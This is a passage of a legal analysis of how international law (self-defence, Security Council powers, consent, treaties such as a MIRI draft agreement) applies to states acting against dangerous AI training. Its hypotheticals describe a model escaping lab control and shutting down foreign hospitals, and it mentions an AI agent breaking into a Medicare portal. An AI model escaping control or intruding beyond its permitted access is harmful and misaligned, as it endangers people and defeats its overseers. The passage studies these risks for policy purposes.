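Many governments accept that a state may use force in self-defence before it is attacked. They usually cite the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that carried supplies to rebels in Canada. In December 1837, a British force crossed the Niagara River and burned the ship, and at least one American died. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted this standard in 1842 but insisted that it had met it.

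Lawyers disagree about whether this right survived the Charter. A high-level UN panel said in 2004 that it had, and that a state may use force first if an attack is imminent, nothing else would stop it and the response is proportionate. Many states, including members of the Non-Aligned Movement, resist any expansion of Article 51 beyond its wording. The ICJ has never ruled on the question.

Some governments have also loosened the meaning of "imminent". In 2017 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that an attack can be imminent even if nobody knows exactly where it will happen or what form it will take. He would consider how likely and how large the attack is, and whether the defender will have another chance to stop it. The Tallinn Manual similarly says a state may act when it has its last chance to defend itself, but only if the attacker is "clearly committed" to launching an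 armed attack.

A government worried about a rival's superintelligence can argue that its last chance to act comes before the rival finishes training, but it will have much more trouble proving that the rival has decided to attack. The rival may want the system for medicine, commercial profit or its own defence, or may not have decided how to use it. Corn and Jensen conclude that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States. The conclusion might be different if a government had nearly finished its system and had announced that it would use it to disarm its neighbours.

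The training case is even weaker, because the company expects to lose control but nobody intends to attack anyone. Even if disaster is near, this looks like an approaching accident, which international law covers mainly through the duty to prevent harm and the plea of necessity.

### Iraq's reactor in 1981

Attacks on nuclear sites are the closest evidence of how states treat force against a future capability. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel said Iraq wanted the reactor to make nuclear weapons. It also argued that it had to act before the reactor began operating, because bombing it later could spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

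Israel made a last-window argument, and the Security Council unanimously rejected it. In Resolution 487, the Council strongly condemned the strike as a clear violation of the Charter and said Iraq was entitled to appropriate redress. Britain's representative, using the language of the *Caroline*, said there had been no "instant or overwhelming necessity for self-defence". The United States voted for the resolution only on the ground that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means, so its vote shows little about whether the threat was close enough.

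The resolution also recognised the right of Iraq and all other states to develop nuclear and other technology for peaceful purposes. A host state would surely quote that passage to defend its AI company. Other governments could respond that Iraq had accepted international inspections, while no international inspectors visit AI laboratories. The lack of inspections is a good reason to demand them, but it does not make a training run an armed attack.

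In 2005, the ICJ confirmed a narrow approach to self-defence when it rejected Uganda's claim that it had sent troops into the Congo to defend itself. The Court described the security needs Uganda cited as "essentially preventative", and said Article 51 does not let a state use force to protect "perceived security interests" outside the article's strict limits.

Some scholars want a wider right to use force. Grimal and Pollard (2023), for instance, argue for acting against threats that are not yet imminent, a case they call provocative.

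### Iran's nuclear sites in 2025

Governments reacted very differently to the 2025 attacks on Iran. Israel began a large air campaign on 13 June, and the United States bombed nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. In letters to the Security Council, Israel invoked anticipatory self-defence and the United States invoked the collective defence of Israel, according to Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025). The paper concludes that both uses of force were unlawful. The G7 governments affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while the BRICS countries, which include China, Russia, India and Brazil, condemned the strikes as a breach of international law. The Security Council did not condemn the strikes, but this is little evidence that they were lawful, because the United States could have vetoed any resolution.

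Legal scholars were mostly critical. A group of them argued in a petition on Völkerrechtsblog that "preventive self-defense" has no basis in the UN Charter or customary law. But Michael Schmitt, the general editor of the *Tallinn Manual*, was open to treating the Israeli operation as lawful anticipatory self-defence, according to Just Security.

The mixed reaction suggests that some governments now tolerate earlier action than they did in 1981, at least against Iran, but it is weaker evidence of a new rule. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ held that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by relying on an exception to that rule. Israel and the United States both claimed self-defence, and governments that merely said Israel could defend itself did not necessarily accept that it could destroy any dangerous capability it found.

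When the two countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, the American government relied less on a future threat to justify the strikes. Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, wrote that they were part of an armed conflict that had been going on "for years" (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2026). Critics rejected this argument. Finucane (2026), in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, argued that the American letter to the Security Council did not identify a legal basis for the attack. Hamilton (2026), in *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran*, called the strikes "an unequivocal violation of the UN Charter".

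Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison weakens their legal case. Israel could point to Iranian missile attacks in 2024 and Iran's support for armed groups fighting Israel, but most legal scholars were not persuaded. Rubinstein's argument would not help a government that had never fought the host state.

The strikes on nuclear sites also raise doubts about whether bombing works. After the 1981 strike, Iraq moved its weapons work into a larger secret programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The 2025 strikes on Iran cut off access for inspectors, who by September could not account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. If a strike would drive AI training into hidden sites, the attacking state would find it harder to argue that force was necessary.

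### When the AI does the damage

Suppose the model in the training case escapes and shuts down hospitals in a neighbouring country, and hundreds of patients die. A state that deliberately caused the same harm with a cyber operation would almost certainly have used force. But Article 2(4) binds states, and no state ordered this attack. If the host state's defence laboratory trained the model, the state is responsible for the laboratory's conduct, and the remaining question is whether a state can use force unintentionally.

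Most writers on the subject say a state cannot accidentally breach Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which bans the use of force. Some require that the state intended to hit the particular target, others only that it intended to use force against the particular country, and others only that it intended to use force against someone. The accidental escape of an AI system would not meet any of these requirements. Buchan rejects all three and argues that a state can breach Article 2(4) without fault.

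Buchan's best evidence comes from two American mistakes. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of an outdated map, and China called this a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not". In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they mistook for a fighter. Iran told the ICJ that a mistake would not have made the act less unlawful. Buchan also finds that none of the published state positions on cyber operations requires intent. Australia and New Zealand refer to effects that are "intended or reasonably expected".

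This evidence is suggestive but limited. China did not specifically mention the ban on force, and Iran mainly argued that the Americans had fired at the airliner deliberately. In both cases, the American forces also meant to fire at something, whereas a laboratory that loses control of a model has not decided to use force.

Buchan limits a state's responsibility to harm that would not have happened without its conduct and that a reasonable state would have foreseen. If a state sends an AI system into another country's networks without being reasonably confident about what the system will do, he would hold the state responsible for almost everything that follows. He considers software that a state built only to copy files, but that deletes them or shuts down networks on its own to reach its goal. As far as he knew, AI was not yet that advanced, but OpenAI's agent has since come close by breaking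 into the Medicare portal.

The host state in the training case would struggle to argue that the escape was unforeseeable, because it had read tests predicting a loss of control. It could still argue that Buchan is writing about systems that states deploy against or inside other countries, whereas its model escaped from a laboratory at home. In his closest example, a state plants malicious software in a foreign nuclear plant, and a technician there accidentally releases it onto the internet. Buchan would hold that state responsible for the damage elsewhere, but, unlike the host state, it chose to launch a hostile operation.

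Even if the neighbour proves a breach of Article 2(4), it must separately prove an armed attack before it can use force. Hundreds of deaths would probably be grave enough to qualify. The claim could still fail for lack of a hostile purpose, because in *Oil Platforms* the ICJ asked whether the attacker had aimed at the United States. The court noted that the missile had been fired from too far away to be aimed at the American-flagged tanker it hit, and could only have been programmed to strike some target in Kuwaiti waters. Many lawyers criticise this reasoning, but a host state would use it to argue that an AI system with no chosen victim cannot commit an armed attack.

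Force used in self-defence must also be able to stop the harm. Once a dangerous model has spread to other servers, bombing the laboratory would only be punishment, which the law of self-defence does not allow. It might also kill the engineers who could help shut the model down.

The Medicare intrusion fell far below all of these thresholds, so Australia could not have claimed a right to use force even if an American agency had run the agent.

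### A host state that is "unwilling or unable"

If a private company trained the escaped model, the victim state would not be responding to an attack by another state. It might instead rely on the doctrine that a state may use force against a non-state attacker in another country if that country is "unwilling or unable" to stop the attacks. The United States made this argument in a 2014 letter to the Security Council about strikes on Islamic State in Syria, and Australia did the same in 2015.

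The doctrine remains disputed. Its supporters point out that after the attacks of September 2001, the Council recognised the right of self-defence without naming any state as the attacker. Opponents such as Mexico and Brazil fear that strong states will use it to bomb weak ones. In 2004, the ICJ described Article 51 as dealing with an armed attack by one state against another, but in 2005 it avoided the question of whether states may act in self-defence against non-state attackers.

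AI might make the doctrine even easier to abuse, since few governments could stop a sophisticated AI attack on their own. Terranova (2023), writing about AI in the hands of non-state groups, proposes removing "unable" from the test. The doctrine would then allow an attack only if the host government refused to act, and not if it tried to help but lacked the skill. The host state in the training case would count as unwilling, because it could stop the project and chooses not to.

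That unwillingness does not give other states a right to strike before the model escapes. The doctrine concerns where a victim may respond to an armed attack, so there must be an attack or, on the more permissive view, an imminent one. It is uncertain whether the doctrine would apply after the escape, because Islamic State was an organisation with leaders and aims, and a runaway program may have neither. If a terrorist group stole the model and used it to kill people, the argument for using force would be much closer to existing practice.

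If copies of the AI were running in an uninvolved country whose government refused to switch off the servers while people were dying, the victim state would have a better case for acting without permission. Even then, remotely deleting the copies would be much easier to justify than a missile strike.

### The data centre strikes of March 2026

States have already bombed data centres, though not to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. On 1 March 2026, during the war that followed the American and Israeli attack on Iran, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain (Moffet and Travers, *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*). UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. Moffet and Travers also report that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres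 in Tehran on 5 March.

These strikes mainly raised questions about lawful targeting under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct during war and applies to every side, whoever started the fighting. An attacker may hit only military objectives, meaning objects that make an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. Iran said the centres supported its enemies' military and intelligence work. UNIDIR found no public information that could confirm or refute this. Moffet and Travers consider the Iranian attacks likely war crimes.

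A data centre that serves an army as well as civilians can be a military objective, but the attacker must compare the military gain with the expected harm to civilians. A bomb cannot destroy only one customer's files, and Moffet and Travers point to hospitals, water supplies and transport systems that may depend on the same building. They and UNIDIR raise the possibility that governments must keep military and civilian computing physically apart.

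The Gulf strikes are therefore no precedent for bombing a laboratory in peacetime, but a government that did so would be bound by the same targeting rules as well as by Article 2(4). A company's data centre is a civilian object unless its nature, location, use or intended purpose makes it military. If the company is training a commercial model, the danger of an accident does not by itself make the building a military objective, so a strike could be unlawful even if the attacker somehow had a valid claim of self-defence. A defence laboratory training a model for military use is much more likely to be a lawful target under these rules, but the attacker would still have to show an armed attack first.

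## Action through the Security Council or by treaty

Authorisation by the UN Security Council or consent from the host state can make it lawful to cut off promised trade, sabotage a training run or even bomb a data centre, although the host state has attacked nobody and broken no rule. The host state may have given its consent years earlier in a treaty. As of early December 2026, neither the Council nor any treaty had authorised such measures against a dangerous AI project.

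### What the Council can order

The Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, every UN member has agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. Before using its strongest powers, which are in Chapter VII, the Council normally determines under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

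The Security Council can then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as stopping trade, freezing assets or cutting communications. If it considers these inadequate, it can use force under Article 42. The UN never received the troops provided for in the Charter, so in practice the Council authorises willing states to use force. In 1990, for example, it let them use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait.

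Under Article 103, states' obligations under the Charter prevail over their obligations under other treaties. Libya refused to hand over two men suspected of blowing up an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, arguing that an aviation treaty allowed it to prosecute them itself. In March 1992, the Council ordered Libya to hand them over and imposed sanctions. Two weeks later, the ICJ denied Libya's request for interim protection because the Council's order appeared to override the treaty. If the Council banned chip sales to the host state in the training case, a supplier state would likewise have to stop selling, regardless of its trade agreements.

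What states must or may do under a Security Council resolution depends on its wording. They must do what the Council "decides", but usually not what it "urges". They also may not go beyond what a resolution authorises, so one that only condemned a training run would not permit states to bomb the data centre involved. When the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003, they argued that the Council's 1990 authorisation to use force had revived, but most international lawyers disagreed.

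### Whether AI development could be a threat to the peace

The Charter does not define a "threat to the peace". The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges said in 1995 that the term is more a political concept than a legal one, although the Council must stay within the UN's purposes and principles. The host state could not block Chapter VII enforcement measures by calling AI a domestic matter, because the Charter exempts those measures from its protection of domestic affairs.

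The Security Council has found threats to international peace and security even where there was no attacker, as with the Ebola outbreak in West Africa in 2014. But its Ebola resolution mostly asked states to send help and lift travel restrictions, so it is weak precedent for coercing a government.

A better precedent for the training case is Resolution 1696 of July 2006, in which the Council demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, "including research and development". Iran insisted that it had a treaty right to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes. Nobody had shown that it possessed a bomb, but the Council made the suspension mandatory and added sanctions that December. If the Council can stop enrichment research because of where it might lead, it can presumably stop a training run for the same reason. But its evidence on Iran came from years of reports by international inspectors,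 who had caught the country hiding nuclear work, while its evidence in the training case would be one company's test results.

*Aware but Unwired*, a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, identifies five gaps in how the Council deals with AI. One is that the implications of AI for Article 39 remain "underdeveloped". The paper also observes that the Council was built to deal with identifiable actors and attributable conduct. That is a serious problem when nobody knows who launched an AI-assisted cyberattack. It matters less in the training case, where the company and the host state are known, and the Ebola resolution suggests that the Council does not need a culprit to act.

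The Security Council could lawfully treat a sufficiently dangerous training run as a threat to the peace. The Medicare intrusion alone would be a much more unusual basis for that finding, since no patient lost care and the two governments are close allies.

### Duties for every state: Resolution 1540

The Council can also impose general duties on all states. In early 2004, the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted selling nuclear technology abroad through a private network. That April, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which declares the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to the peace. Every state must refrain from helping non-state actors get such weapons, pass and enforce laws against attempts by those actors to get them, and control related materials through measures such as secure storage and export checks. A committee reviews states' reports,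 but the resolution sets no automatic penalty for a state that fails to comply.

Resolution 1540 may already apply to a small part of AI. Its definition of "related materials" includes technology that could be used to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, provided a multilateral arrangement or a national control list covers it. If a state put the weights of a model that can design pathogens on its control list, the resolution would arguably require the state to guard them. This has little effect where governments do not list model weights, and the United States repealed most of its controls on them in November.

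A version written for AI might require every state to license large training runs, track advanced chips and punish companies that evade the rules. The host state in the training case would then be in breach if it did nothing, and no one would need to argue about whether an old duty from pollution cases covers software.

The drafters would have to change Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor, which is a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". If they copied that phrase, a government could exempt its AI company from the new resolution by granting it a licence, and a defence laboratory would be exempt even without one.

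Some governments objected in 2004 that the Security Council's fifteen members were legislating for everyone else. The objection would be stronger for AI because no treaty limits frontier training. By 2004, most states had already joined treaties against chemical and biological weapons, so the Council was partly filling gaps in rules they had accepted.

### What the Council heard in September 2026

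The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under Britain's presidency, and the United States convened a second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). On 23 September 2026, France convened the first meeting to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that AI spreads cyber, biological and chemical expertise that can be used for peaceful or harmful ends, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That argument would place frontier AI within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

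Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the ambassadors that "the dangers are real and imminent". He rejected the companies' claim that competition traps them, saying they could choose to slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

Developers also asked for rules. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, and called for common standards and fast incident reporting. It also reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify what frontier models can do. In the remarks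 Xinhua reported, neither man asked for sanctions or a finding under Article 39.

The American representative, Michael Kratsios, answered that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to "constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language account. China's ambassador called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) said China was not opposed to international oversight within the UN.

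The meeting was a briefing, and the press accounts mention no resolution, vote or agreed statement. Council members can find it difficult to agree even on non-binding wording. Earlier that month, they reportedly had tense talks over a statement on terrorism, partly because of its new language on technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

The Center on International Cooperation argues that Council debates also affect the law more slowly, because states help to form customary international law when they repeat ideas such as "meaningful human control". That may be true of military AI, where many governments use the phrase. For limits on frontier training, the September debate is better read as evidence that no custom exists, because the country with the leading AI companies opposed new global rules.

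### The veto

A Security Council resolution on anything but procedure needs nine votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it. The United States and China can therefore each block measures against their own developers. Russia used its veto in a similar way in February 2022, to block a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions about peaceful settlement, not on enforcement under Chapter VII.

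In the training case, Council action is therefore close to impossible if the host state is the United States or China. It is much more likely if the host is a smaller country with no protector among the permanent five. The United States, China and Russia repeatedly voted together for sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017 because none of them wanted a new nuclear power. They might likewise want to stop a third country that was about to lose control of an advanced model. But such agreement can weaken, as it had by 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

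Smaller states could fairly complain that the Council would police every country except China and the United States, where most of the danger arises. Those two could also use the Council to protect their lead by calling any new competitor reckless.

When the Council is deadlocked, the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, can condemn a project. It can also recommend that states act together, a power it has claimed since 1950. A recommendation does not bind the host state, and most lawyers would not accept it as an excuse for breaking a treaty. It would mainly help governments that wanted political justification for retorsion.

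### Consent

Under Article 20 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state can also make another state's conduct lawful by validly consenting to it, as long as the conduct stays within the limits of that consent. Someone with authority to speak for the state must give consent freely and clearly, before or during the act. A government that does not object until afterwards may have waived its claim, but it did not consent.

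The host state in the training case might invite foreign engineers to examine the model and help contain it. The engineers could then work in the data centre without violating the state's sovereignty, but they could not copy the weights for their own government unless the invitation covered that. An invitation from the company alone does not allow foreign officials to exercise public powers, such as seizing equipment, because the company cannot waive the host state's rights.

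A state can also withdraw its consent. The Congo let Ugandan troops operate on its territory in the late 1990s, but the ICJ found in 2005 that the Congo had withdrawn this permission by August 1998 and had needed no particular formality to do so. A host state could similarly tell foreign engineers to leave halfway through their work. A treaty is more secure, because a state that has promised to admit inspectors breaches the treaty if it turns them away.

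States have agreed in advance to intervention in their own territory. A 1960 treaty let Britain, Greece and Turkey each "take action" to restore Cyprus's constitutional order if joint action proved impossible. Turkey relied on the treaty to justify its 1974 invasion, but Cyprus denied that "action" could mean military force. Lawyers still disagree about whether such a clause can permit force if the government in power at the time objects.

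### Treaties and states that stay outside

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent. The state must accept the obligation expressly and in writing. If a hundred countries banned AI training above a certain size by treaty, a host state that had refused to join could continue without breaching the ban.

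The ban might eventually bind a state that hasn't joined the treaty, by becoming customary international law. In 1969, the ICJ rejected an attempt by Denmark and the Netherlands to hold West Germany to a rule for dividing the seabed. The rule came from a convention that West Germany had signed but never ratified, and the court held that it had not become custom. The court said a treaty rule might become custom quickly if participation was widespread and included the states whose interests were "specially affected". For frontier AI, those states surely include the United States and China, so a treaty without them would be a weak basis for custom.

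Members can still use trade to put pressure on states that stay out. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, members stopped importing the restricted chemicals from non-members, which gave those states a commercial reason to join. Members of an AI treaty could similarly withhold chips from non-members, if their trade agreements allow it.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

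The most detailed proposal for such a treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published in November 2025. They propose that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The two countries would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement.

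The main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Members would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have been over the limit.

A number like this makes a breach easier to prove, because nobody has to show that the model was dangerous. Other proposals depend more on judgment. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, favour a threshold above which a network of national AI safety institutes audits each project and can pause it. They acknowledge that the science of testing for dangerous capabilities is immature, and note that Britain's institute says its tests cannot certify a model as safe. Some researchers would therefore require developers to prove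 that their models are safe. A treaty can shift the burden of proof in this way, although the ICJ refused to do so in *Pulp Mills*.

To set a clear compute threshold, governments would have to agree on a number. Scholefield and her co-authors found proposals ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Members would also have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improved.

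Under the MIRI draft, members would accept a great deal of intrusion from one another. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Members would also help each other's intelligence agencies find hidden chips, and could demand inspections of suspicious sites. All of this would be lawful among members because they had consented to it.

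For countries that stay out, the researchers propose incentives first, such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, then economic sanctions if necessary. They expect that a coalition including both superpowers could bring in other potential developers or "sufficiently suppress other AI development".

The harshest measures are in Article XII of the version published online with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, a member may take "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage and seizing chips as well as military strikes. Except in an emergency, it should first try milder steps, such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Other members promise not to retaliate. Whether each step would be lawful depends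 on whether the target has joined:

| Step | Against a member | Against a non-member |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Lawful within the terms of the agreement | Needs that state's own consent |
| Economic sanctions | Lawful if the agreement sets aside the members' trade promises to each other | Lawful as retorsion if they break no promise; otherwise they need an exception, an excuse or a Council decision |
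| Remote sabotage short of force | Probably lawful through advance consent | Needs a countermeasure, necessity or a Council decision |
| Military strike | Disputed, even with advance consent | Needs a valid claim of self-defence or Council authorisation |

A non-member does not breach the agreement by training above the threshold, so members could not treat that training alone as the prior wrong that justifies a countermeasure. If members bombed a non-member, the agreement's promise not to retaliate would not protect them either, because the non-member never made that promise.

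If one party to an AI treaty secretly broke the limit on training, the law of treaties would probably let each of the others suspend its own obligations. But they could then start training as well, which is the race the treaty is meant to prevent. This is a good reason to write specific penalties into the treaty.

The coalition could ask the Security Council to adopt the training limit under Chapter VII, making it binding on every UN member, including those that had refused to sign the treaty. The United States and China hold two of the five vetoes, but they would still need to persuade Russia, Britain, France and enough elected members. An agreement between the two governments would therefore remove the main obstacle to both a treaty and a Council resolution. The MIRI researchers concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

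### The Secretary-General's call and the Paris Call

At the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day, he told the Security Council that it had a special duty to keep competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

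Guterres called for negotiations, but he cannot make states hold them. Article 99 of the UN Charter lets the Secretary-General bring any matter he thinks threatens peace to the Security Council's attention, but the Council's members decide what to do about it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

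Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign, and OpenAI's signature cannot bind the American government.

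Neither document gives a government permission to inspect a foreign laboratory, suspend a treaty or interfere with a training run. If OpenAI failed to report another intrusion promptly, Australia could accuse it of breaking its promise, but could not use the Paris Call to justify a countermeasure against the United States. The promises may still matter as evidence of what careful governments do. France or Canada, for example, would find it awkward to argue in a later dispute that due diligence cannot require outside testing and prompt warnings.
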